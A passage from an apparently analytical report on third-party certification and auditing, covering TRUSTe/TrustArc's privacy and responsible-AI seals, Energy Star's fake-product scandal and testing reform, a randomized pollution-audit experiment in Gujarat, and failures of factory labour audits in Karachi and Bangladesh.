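A later case came closer to that question. In April 2017 TRUSTe agreed to pay New York $100,000 over its children's programme. US law restricts the tracking of children under 13, and TRUSTe was supposed to scan its customers' sites for other companies' trackers. According to InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017), the Attorney General alleged that TRUSTe left most or all of the children's pages on those sites out of its scans, did not give customers the relevant results, and accepted customers' word that the trackers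 it did find were legal. The settlement required TRUSTe to scan a substantial portion of its clients' sites. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement* (2017) reports that the Attorney General called this the first action against a privacy compliance company over children's privacy.

The certificate also had legal value, which gave companies a reason to buy it even if parents never looked at the seal. The FTC had approved the programme as a "safe harbor" that protects members from enforcement. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* reports that New York had earlier accused four companies of letting outsiders track children on their sites. Viacom, Mattel and Jumpstart paid $835,000 between them, while Hasbro, which belonged to TRUSTe's programme, paid no fine.

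Babel replied that New York had investigated the period before the FTC's order became final, and that TRUSTe had since improved its processes. If so, the case adds evidence about TRUSTe's conduct before the order but doesn't show whether the order worked.

### TrustArc and its certificate for responsible AI

TRUSTe renamed itself TrustArc in 2017 and kept the old name for its seals. A panel of American, Singaporean and Japanese officials oversees certification for cross-border data transfers. In the Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agent Application Materials and APEC Joint Oversight Panel Recommendation Report* (2024), the panel confirmed that TrustArc had recertified companies in that programme every year since 2013. Within six months of each certification, TrustArc also checks that the company's website shows the approved privacy notice and uses the seal properly. TrustArc's stated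 procedures have improved, but the panel examined policies and procedures and did not measure how certified companies treat personal data.

The panel also noted that TrustArc cannot fine a company that breaks the rules. It can suspend or expel the company and, in some cases, refer it to a regulator. TrustArc said it believed no business would sign a contract that allowed fines, and the panel accepted this.

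In March 2024 TrustArc launched a certification for responsible AI, and MediaNews4U reports that the advertising company Integral Ad Science was among the first to earn it. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* lists seven "pillars", which include safety, explainability and fairness "with risk of harmful bias managed". TrustArc's staff guide the applicant through an assessment, report any gaps and suggest how to close them. The applicant then gets a TRUSTe seal and a letter of attestation, followed by an annual review. TrustArc therefore owns the scheme, advises applicants, audits them and certifies them.

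TrustArc's web page *TRUSTe Data Privacy Certification Standards* says that holders of the AI certificate must also follow its general rules for certified companies. TrustArc's *Assurance Program Governance Standards* (2023) sets out those rules in a version that predates the AI programme. A company loses its certificate if it fails to complete its annual review by the anniversary of its last certification, a rule that addresses the failure the FTC found. But TrustArc still relies on the company's answers to a questionnaire and on evidence the company supplies, and the company may define the scope "broadly or narrowly" to suit its business goals. TrustArc may demand an on-site audit at the company's expense, but the rules do not routinely require one. They do provide for random checks of websites that display the seal, which can catch an outdated privacy notice but would not reveal that a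 company's hiring model rejects too many women.

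## Energy Star: fake products, then compulsory testing

Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, once relied mostly on applicants' own claims, much as TRUSTe did. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the label in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined in 1996. By 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models, which generally had to be 10 to 25% more efficient than the federal minimum.

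To get the label, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement and sent in a form with the product's energy figures. The form was enough for a refrigerator, but a few products, such as compact fluorescent bulbs, also needed results from an accredited laboratory. A good deal of money depended on these forms, because federal agencies had to buy efficient products, buyers of some labelled products could claim tax credits, and the government had just set aside about $300 million for rebates on labelled appliances.

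### Twenty invented products

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star's vetting by inventing four manufacturing firms with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones (*Energy Star Program*, 2010). All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody phoned them or visited their addresses, and they could download the label before they had an approved product.

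The firms then sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. They got it for 15, were refused it for two, and had heard nothing about the other three when the investigation ended.

The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. It also approved an alarm clock called Black Gold, which was a foot and a half high and ran on petrol. An automated system handled the application and flagged only unusual figures, and EPA officials admitted that probably nobody had read the product description. An air cleaner got the label although the firm's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. An official did question a dehumidifier whose stated efficiency was 20% higher than that of any on the list, but it got the label after the firm confirmed the figure by email.

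Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials refused two of them after checking a claim with somebody other than the applicant. One was a ventilating fan, which the Home Ventilating Institute, an industry laboratory, said it had not tested as the firm claimed. The other was a light bulb that had no certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner should have had a file number from a safety laboratory, but the firm left the space blank and officials accepted its assurance by email. The fourth product, a string of lights with test results from an invented laboratory, was among the three that got no answer.

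The forms threatened to prosecute anyone who lied on them, though some cited the wrong part of the US legal code. Real companies found two of the fake firms on the Energy Star website and asked to buy their products.

### How accurate the labels were before the reform

GAO showed how easily a fraudster could get the label, but not how many manufacturers had done so. Officials replied that they tested some products already on sale and that competitors tested one another's. GAO did not examine these controls, but they sometimes worked. After complaints from competitors, DOE looked into how LG Electronics measured the energy use of certain refrigerators, and later ordered the company to take the label off some of them.

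Early tests of real products were reassuring. According to EPA's *Integrity Report 2007* (2007), the agency had tested 172 models in ten product categories, and three had failed. In 2007, EPA's own inspector general found no evidence that self-certification was effective. But the inspector general's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) reported that almost all the labelled products tested met the standard and most exceeded it.

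DOE got worse results in a pilot programme in 2010. It chose 239 models of household appliances and had independent laboratories test one unit of each (DOE 2012). If that unit missed the Energy Star limit by more than 5%, DOE could test up to seven more, because one bad unit does not prove that the whole model is bad. In the first round, 44 models (18%) missed the limit by more than 5%. Further tests cleared 12 of them, and DOE referred 24, or 10% of the original sample, to EPA. It did not retest the other eight, some of which were no longer on sale.

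DOE referred 22% of the freezers and 17% of the room air conditioners to EPA, but none of the 19 water heaters. Such differences between product types may explain why EPA's earlier tests, which probably covered mostly other types, found so few failures.

Even in the pilot, about nine in ten models seem to have deserved their label, although the programme at that time would certify a petrol-driven clock. The appliances in the pilot had to meet compulsory federal efficiency standards, so their manufacturers had other reasons to measure energy use properly. Most label holders can thus be honest even when the certifier is lax, so assessing a label requires both covert tests of the certifier and tests of the products that label holders sell.

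### Testing before and after sale

Energy Star was an unusually easy label to fix. Its criteria are typically measurable limits, such as the most electricity a refrigerator may use in a year, so two competent laboratories should get roughly the same result. An auditor can also buy the refrigerator in a shop, so the manufacturer cannot prepare that unit for inspection, although it could design every unit to recognise a test, as some carmakers did. By contrast, an auditor checking whether a company reviews its software for fairness has to ask the company for its records.

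EPA and DOE agreed on the main changes in September 2009, before GAO published its findings, and the new rules took effect on 1 January 2011. A manufacturer must now have each product tested in a laboratory that EPA recognises, and an independent certifier must review the results before the manufacturer can use the label. According to Energy Star's website, there are more than 20 certifiers and more than 500 laboratories. A manufacturer's own laboratory can still do the testing if it joins a witnessed or supervised testing programme, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. Certifiers must also tell EPA which products they reviewed and found ineligible, which should make it harder for a manufacturer to get a rejected product approved by another certifier.

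A test before sale cannot show whether the manufacturer later switches to a cheaper compressor, so certifiers also test models already on the market. Energy Star currently requires them to test at least 10% of the models in most categories each year, and at least 5% for computers, televisions, windows and a few others. EPA may nominate up to half of these models, and the certifier picks the rest at random. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) lists reasons for choosing a model non-randomly, including earlier failures, high sales, and a request from a competitor or consumer group.

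Under ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*, the certifier obtains the product, sends it to a recognised laboratory and must report any failure to EPA within two business days. The brand's owner can dispute the result. If EPA upholds the failure, its *Disqualification Procedures* (2018) provide for removing the model from the list of qualified products, naming it on a public list of failures, and alerting utilities that have asked for such notices. To check that the label is removed, EPA audited labels in shops until 2016 and has since relied on checks of websites.

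Manufacturers pay for the tests, so the usual conflict of interest remains. It may be worse here, because a certifier that finds a failure annoys a customer and may expose its own earlier mistake. But the certifier cannot choose all the models it tests, and DOE runs a separate, publicly funded programme to test products it has reason to suspect.

### Failure rates since 2011

The overall failure rate seems to have changed little in the first dozen years. ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) reports that 97.2% of heating and cooling products in one trade association's programme complied in 2012. This was four percentage points above the Energy Star average, so that average was about 93%. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) puts average compliance in 2023 at 94%. That year 1,218 models were tested and 74 were disqualified, whereas TRUSTe had hardly ever revoked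 a certificate.

The average for 2023 hides large differences between products:

| Product type | Models tested in 2023 | Models disqualified in 2023 | Disqualified per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps (light bulbs) | 21 | 18 | 86 |
| Commercial fryers | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| Luminaires (light fittings) | 79 | 25 | 32 |
| Ceiling fans | 38 | 4 | 11 |
| Windows, doors and skylights | 75 | 4 | 5 |
| Refrigerators and freezers of all kinds | 197 | 5 | 3 |
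| Computers, displays and imaging equipment | 226 | 4 | 2 |
| Heating, cooling and air cleaning | 332 | 3 | 1 |
| All others | 242 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 1,218 | 74 | 6 |

The last column is only a rough guide to failure rates, because some models that EPA disqualified in 2023 had failed a test in an earlier year. This matters most for small groups such as lamps and fryers. Still, lighting was clearly the main problem. Without lamps and luminaires, the overall failure rate would have been just under 3%.

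The figures do not represent the market either. EPA can nominate models it suspects, and its summary does not separate these from the randomly selected ones. If nominated models failed at least as often as the others, the failure rate among the random ones was between zero and about 6%. EPA could show the actual rate by publishing results for the two groups separately. The figures also count models rather than sales, so a bulb in a million homes counts the same as one that hardly anybody bought.

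Some suspect models may also escape testing, because certifiers rely on manufacturers to tell them which models are still available. A manufacturer can keep a model out of the testing pool by reporting it as discontinued, but the model then also loses its place on the list of qualified products.

Comparing similar products before and after the reform is a better way to judge it. In 2023 certifiers tested 189 household refrigerators and freezers, washing machines, dishwashers, water heaters and room air conditioners, broadly the same kinds of product as in DOE's pilot. EPA disqualified at most six of them, or about 3%, whereas in 2010 DOE had referred 10% of its pilot models to EPA. EPA disqualified none of the 20 room air conditioners, although room air conditioners had been among the worst products in the pilot.

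That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the testing caused the improvement. The two programmes chose and retested models differently, and in the 13 years between them the technology changed and the limits were revised. There was also no comparable group of products that the reform didn't cover.

Several brands may sell compact fluorescent bulbs from the same factory, so from 2013 EPA required a brand with a failed bulb to have other bulbs from that factory tested and to document better quality control there. According to Energy Star's archive, the disqualification rate for these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully". This is EPA's judgement of its own work, and manufacturers may also have improved as the technology matured. The extra scrutiny did not solve the problem permanently, since EPA later found disproportionate failure rates among LED bulbs too.

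A low failure rate also does not show how well certifiers screen applications. Submitting another fake product, like the petrol-driven clock, would test their screening. But GAO's 2011 follow-up relied on documents and interviews, and the inspector general's reports of 2007, 2009 and 2010 all predate compulsory certification.

### Costs and objections

That follow-up, GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), drew on interviews with retailers, utilities, trade associations and a random sample of 23 manufacturers, too few to represent the whole industry. Most valued the label and said that losing it would hurt their business. But some complained about the rising cost of certification, and some manufacturers were considering taking part less. Manufacturers were still seeking the label despite the cost, and certifiers had sent EPA about 10,000 new products by May 2011.

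Companies also objected that Energy Star was becoming a form of regulation without the usual protections. The label was legally voluntary, but many said they could not sell in some markets without it. If EPA disqualified a product or set a limit that a manufacturer thought unfair, no independent body other than a court could review the decision. This complaint seems fair. Publicly naming a product is an effective penalty because it reduces sales, so a laboratory error can do real damage. GAO recommended that EPA consider whether it needed an independent review, and EPA neither agreed nor disagreed.

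The public cost is modest. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA spent $32.1 million on the entire programme in 2024 and DOE spent $3.6 million, down from $44.2 million and $4.3 million in 2015. These sums cover much more than product testing, but exclude what manufacturers pay certifiers and laboratories.

### Energy Star in 2026

In early 2025 news emerged that EPA planned to eliminate Energy Star. Congress instead required the agency to spend at least $33 million on it in fiscal year 2026. On 3 March 2026 EPA and DOE agreed that DOE would take over as lead agency. The transfer, including the trademark and databases, should be complete by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026).

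Testing is still formally compulsory. EPA updated the minimum shares for each product category in January 2026, but the newest results on the programme's integrity page are for 2023. In April the Congressional Research Service noted that the March agreement did not cover how certification testing might change under DOE. Its November update adds that some of the programme's agreements are with EPA alone and would have to be modified.

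Staffing may matter as much as the rules. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that EPA's workforce fell from 16,155 to 12,448 in the first half of 2025 and that Energy Star lost many of its long-serving staff. DOE's experience with efficiency programmes gives supporters some hope (Freedman, 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*), but the law firm Beveridge & Diamond found little public evidence that DOE had enforced its own compulsory appliance standards in the 14 months before March 2026. On the day it signed the agreement with EPA, however, DOE sued an air-conditioner manufacturer for breaking those standards.

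EPA ended the label for most lamps and luminaires at the end of 2024 because lighting in general had become more efficient. These were the products that failed most often, so future failure rates will probably look better whatever DOE does.

EPA has not worked on updating the criteria since early 2025. The two agencies had agreed in 2009 to review the limits for household appliances every three years, or once labelled models reached about 35% of the market. Without such reviews, ordinary models gradually catch up with the limits. If every refrigerator in a shop qualifies, the label doesn't help buyers choose between them, even if it is accurate. In 2010, the inspector general had already found that EPA was trying to qualify as many products as possible at the expense of identifying the most efficient ones.

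## Pollution audits in Gujarat: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies that want the Energy Star label still choose and pay the certifiers that examine their products. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this kind of arrangement distorts the results of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They ended it for some plants, kept it for others and measured actual pollution in both groups. The law required the audits, and a plant got no label for passing. But plants normally hired their own auditors, as label holders often do, and a second person could repeat the auditors' measurements.

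### The old system

The audits began after farmers sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop industries from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an independent audit every year, in addition to inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. This account comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment.

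Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, recommended improvements, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The rules required each audit team to have four members with relevant degrees, to renew its certification every two years and to audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

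Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Most of the plants the economists later studied were textile mills, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices auditors could not have taken all the required measurements, so they must have reported some numbers without measuring them.

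The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, arguing in part that the regulator never acted on the reports. They lost in 2010, and the court told the regulator to make sure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office" (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

### The auditor's conflict of interest

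An auditor who reports a violation at a plant may lose that client, and other plants that hear about it may hire someone else, so a reputation for leniency brings in business. The plant can also make payment depend on what the report says. An auditor who has already agreed on the result with the plant has no reason to spend money measuring pollution, and can therefore charge less than an honest auditor, who has to cover the cost of the measurements.

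Auditors do have some incentives to report accurately. They can lose their licences, and the same four economists found some evidence that audit firms with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices, even in Gujarat. But this reward was evidently too small to keep auditors honest.

Auditors may be biased without deliberately committing fraud. Duflo and her co-authors cite Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If this is the only cause of the bias, new pay rules might not help much.

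Evidence from finance also pointed to a conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Nobody can directly measure a company's creditworthiness, though, whereas the economists in Gujarat could send someone to measure the smoke.

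### The experiment

The economists worked with the regulator and studied all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that met their criteria for the audit requirement. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
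- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. The researchers had raised the money for this pool themselves.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that such backchecks could happen but not when.
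- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the backcheck reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings. This put pollutants with different units on one scale. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, and then took the mean of the two:

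auditor's score = (average for water + average for air) / 2

A score of 0 meant that the readings matched on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system. They did not warn the auditors there, pass the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. Under both systems, they could now compare an auditor's reading with an independent reading of the same pollutant at the same plant. They gave priority to old-system plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the results may not represent every auditor in the market.

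### False reports under the two systems

The limit for particulate matter, the dust and droplets in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the backchecks, 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% of plants exceeded the limit.

Auditors apparently wrote down a number slightly below the limit regardless of how much the plant actually polluted, because such a number attracted no attention and cost nothing to produce. Honest readings could also cluster just under the limit if plants ran their filters only as much as the law required, or if the government had set a limit that most plants could just meet. But then the backchecks would have shown the same cluster, and they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported.

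The pattern held across all eight pollutants that the economists analysed. The figures for the new system are approximate:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not eliminate them. For particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

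Plants in both groups knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could have turned on their filters for the day. A backcheck would then have found more pollution than the audit, even if the auditor was honest. This could explain some of the gap between audit and backcheck readings under the old system. But plants with honest auditors had more reason to prepare, so the experiment may understate how much the auditors improved.

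### The same auditor under both systems

In the first year, 9 of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, as did 15 of the 34 in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the result is not due to the new system attracting better auditors.

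The comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest simply because they earned more or because researchers were watching them, since either should have improved their work at all their plants. The psychological bond between auditor and client also cannot be as unbreakable as Bazerman and his co-authors suggested, at least for work as simple as measuring smoke.

A stricter version of the test, which also uses backchecks to account for differences in true pollution, is less conclusive. It uses far fewer readings, and its estimate of the improvement within firms, though still large, could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

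### Why the parts cannot be separated

Each plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or backchecks would achieve alone. The economists had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some would work without the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a flat fee will not stop it from choosing a lenient one. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring pollution. Without backchecks, an auditor can take the higher fee and accept a bribe too.

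There is some evidence about which parts of the reform mattered. When accuracy pay began in January of the second year, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system and hardly changed under the old one. This suggests that pay mattered, but the comparison is over time, and something else could have changed that month. Backchecks also seem to have mattered. Late in the experiment, audit firms reported more accurately at old-system plants if one of their clients had recently had a backcheck, perhaps because they realised that any plant could be backchecked.

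A scheme owner who copies only the cheapest part of the package therefore cannot expect to get the 80% reduction.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives this as a fall of 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

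The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution a good deal but often still exceeded the limit, and the other plants barely changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit (up to 1.5 times it), fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were a closure warning or an order to cut off the plant's power. Above ten times the limit, more than 70% were. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from an honest audit report and had little reason to change.

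The evidence that the reform reduced pollution is weaker than the evidence that it reduced false reporting. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on several plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank by almost half. They believed the high readings were genuine, since those plants had histories of violations and also had high readings for other pollutants. Among plants that filed audit reports, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and her co-authors took this as a sign that the dirtiest plants under the old system had avoided filing, which is plausible.

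### Twice as many inspections

If auditors are unreliable, a regulator could send more of its own inspectors instead. The same economists tested this at the same time, and *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The inspection rate roughly doubled for a randomly chosen group of plants.

Pollution fell only slightly. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the four economists, explains that plants just above the limit cut their pollution to just below it, while other plants made no large reductions. The plants already had equipment that would have cut their pollution sharply, but few started using it in response to the extra visits.

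The regulator already targeted the plants it expected to be the dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Doubling the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants mostly added visits where inspectors would find moderate violations, which the regulator seldom punished. The extra inspections uncovered many more plants above the pollution limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. In simulations based on these data, inspections of plants chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

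The two experiments are slightly hard to reconcile, because if inspectors already knew the worst polluters, it is unclear why accurate audits made those plants clean up. Inspectors may have had suspicions but too few measurements, since they estimated a year's pollution from a couple of visits of about half an hour each. The economists found that the regulator had poor information even though its guesses were good. An auditor's readings from three seasons may have given the regulator firmer grounds for a severe penalty, though this is conjecture.

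A later trial in Surat shows how much penalties can matter when all factories are monitored in the same way. All 344 factories already had devices that sent continuous readings of their particulate emissions, and researchers put half the factories into a market for pollution permits. According to J-PAL, those factories cut emissions by 20 to 30% relative to those under the ordinary rules. Both groups had the devices, so the improvement came from the market and its incentives.

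### What carries over to voluntary labels

The result on false reporting should carry over to voluntary labels better than the result on pollution. Auditors of voluntary labels have much the same reasons to please their clients as auditors in Gujarat, and the same changes should weaken those reasons. But the fall in pollution depended on a regulator that could shut plants down. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later filed audits. The owner of a labelling scheme can usually do no more than take away the label.

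The other big difference is that label holders can leave their scheme, while plants in Gujarat could not. Even so, about 30% of the plants filed no report in a typical year, often because they said the rule didn't apply to them. More would drop out of a voluntary scheme, probably starting with those that had the most to hide. Their leaving would make the label more accurate, since fewer bad companies would carry it, but it would not make those companies behave better. They might also move to an easier label, as websites could choose TRUSTe over the stricter BBBOnLine.

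In Gujarat, a research team assigned the auditors, working with a regulator that had no fee to lose. Many scheme owners, by contrast, lose money when label holders fail or leave. SGS both owns the Digital Trust Label and audits for it, so choosing auditors at random from its own staff would not make their assignment independent. Energy Star has come closer to the Gujarat design, because EPA can choose some of the models that certifiers test after sale.

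A backcheck needs something that a second auditor can measure independently. For the medical chatbot described earlier, that auditor could check the system's logs a week later to see how quickly nurses had read the urgent conversations. If the criterion required only a policy on fairness, the second auditor would just read the same policy. Duflo and her co-authors also note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments in complex fields may need to last longer than a year. Longer assignments also give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

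They estimated, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. Most of these benefits went to people living nearby, so a company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme would count the cost and ignore most of the benefit. Scheme owners may therefore not adopt such a system unless buyers or governments insist on it. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors and backcheckers might start to collude if it went on longer.

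### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which they didn't receive until January 2015. According to J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, auditors would be "randomly assigned to industrial plants and have their work double-checked for accuracy".

Gujarat kept the first half of that promise. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditor chooses. This was apparently still the practice in 2020, since Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that the year's allotment would take place "through randomization". Plants pay a fixed price, but J-PAL's account of the reform does not mention a central pool. A fixed price stops plants from haggling, but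 if they still pay the auditor directly, they could also make payments on the side.

The regulator did not keep the backchecks. 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were examining the audit reports but nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". The researchers had discovered the false reports through backchecks, so without backchecks Gujarat can't easily tell whether its auditors have gone back to inventing numbers.

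India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019, for plants that included power stations and refineries. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, notes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from official inspections and continuous monitors. The chapter does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they may reflect fraud, carelessness or ordinary variation. The auditors also measured noise only in the daytime, although the limit is different at night. The chapter concludes that the purpose of the scheme was "defeated", mainly because most reports left out the total amount of air pollution and the public could not read any of them.

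### Other states and the national rules

Other Indian regulators showed interest in the reform. Under an order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), the board was to pick auditors at random and pay them itself, which is closer to the experiment than what Gujarat adopted. The order also exempted a class of moderately polluting plants from routine inspection if they submitted such an audit. But 3ie reports that by 2019 neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also held consultations, had changed its system. Both still followed national rules that let plants certify their own compliance.

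In August 2025 the national government issued rules for a new profession of environmental auditors. State regulators were short of staff, with 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors and bar them from other business with the plants they audit. They also create an agency to certify auditors and monitor their work, though the clause on monitoring does not mention repeat measurements.

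The rules are unclear on who chooses the auditor and how the auditor is paid. One rule requires random assignment, but another lets auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. Mongabay-India reads the second rule to mean that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules leave the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines, so they do not yet prevent a company from paying its auditor directly. Auditors must also keep what they learn about a company confidential, which will make it hard for outsiders to check their work.

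## Factory labour audits: certified buildings that burned, and a binding agreement

The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke, which a second team could measure again a few days later. Auditors of working conditions depend much more on what managers show them and what workers dare to tell them. These auditors check factories against rules on child labour, wages, hours and safety, either on behalf of a brand that buys the goods or so that the factory can get a certificate to show any buyer.

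On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that made jeans for export. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for decent working conditions.

### Ali Enterprises

The SA8000 scheme separated the roles that TRUSTe had combined. Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit organisation in New York, owned the standard. A related body, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), accredited the certifiers, including the Italian company RINA, which issued the certificate. But RINA never visited the factory, according to *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* by Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups. It hired another company, RI&CA, which audited the factory in June and July. RI&CA was known for approving an unusually high share of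 Pakistani factories. Separating the roles therefore did little good, because the only people in the chain who had seen the factory worked for a company that SAAS had not examined or accredited.

Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped workers inside. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, call these clear violations of the standard the factory had just passed. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (2012) reports that the factory was not legally registered. Aleem Ahmed, a worker there for five years, told the campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days when auditors came.

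RINA replied, in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed in the two months before the fire. That could be true of a locked door, which a manager can unlock for a visit, but it is harder to believe of the window bars, unless the factory fitted them that summer. Even if RINA was right, a certificate meant to last for years was out of date within weeks. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, described the audit as one of "policies, procedures and documentation", a kind of audit that can easily miss a locked door.

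The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had also sent auditors. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an independent firm audited the factory four times and had no fire safety findings left by the last audit, in December 2011, nine months before the fire. KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith. A commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) argues that the certificate did harm, because once the factory counted as safe, neither its owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve it. Nobody can prove what they would have done without the certificate, but the argument is plausible, and it implies that a false label can do more harm than having no label.

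Five days after the fire, SAI announced that RINA had "voluntarily suspended" its SA8000 audits in Pakistan. SAAS began an investigation and promised a full report in early 2013, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*. RINA reviewed the case with SAAS, and the scheme revised its rules on fire safety. In 2020 the families of the dead were still seeking justice from the companies involved.

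### Rana Plaza

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) reports that social auditing firms, which check working conditions, had visited and approved both this site and the one in Karachi.

The two failures were probably different. Short and colleagues describe the checklist that one of the world's largest social auditing companies used between 2004 and 2009. Its health and safety section had 28 items: seven on emergency preparedness, such as blocked exits and missing first-aid supplies, five on fire safety, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor. None of these headings covers the strength of the building. If the auditors at Rana Plaza used a similar list, they could have answered every question correctly and still missed the risk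 of collapse.

The locked exits in Karachi broke a criterion, so a more careful auditor should have caught them. Preventing the deaths at Rana Plaza would probably have required a structural safety criterion and an engineer to apply it.

### How factories prepare for a visit

According to Human Rights Watch, an audit can cost as little as $645, which pays for only a short visit. The auditor typically tours the site, reads the records and interviews some workers. A dishonest factory can defeat each of these checks. Its managers coach workers on what to say, keep a second set of books that omits illegal overtime, and hide child workers or send them home. They can also pass part of an order to a workshop the auditor doesn't know about. Human Rights Watch found that consultancies in many countries help factories cheat on audits in such ways.

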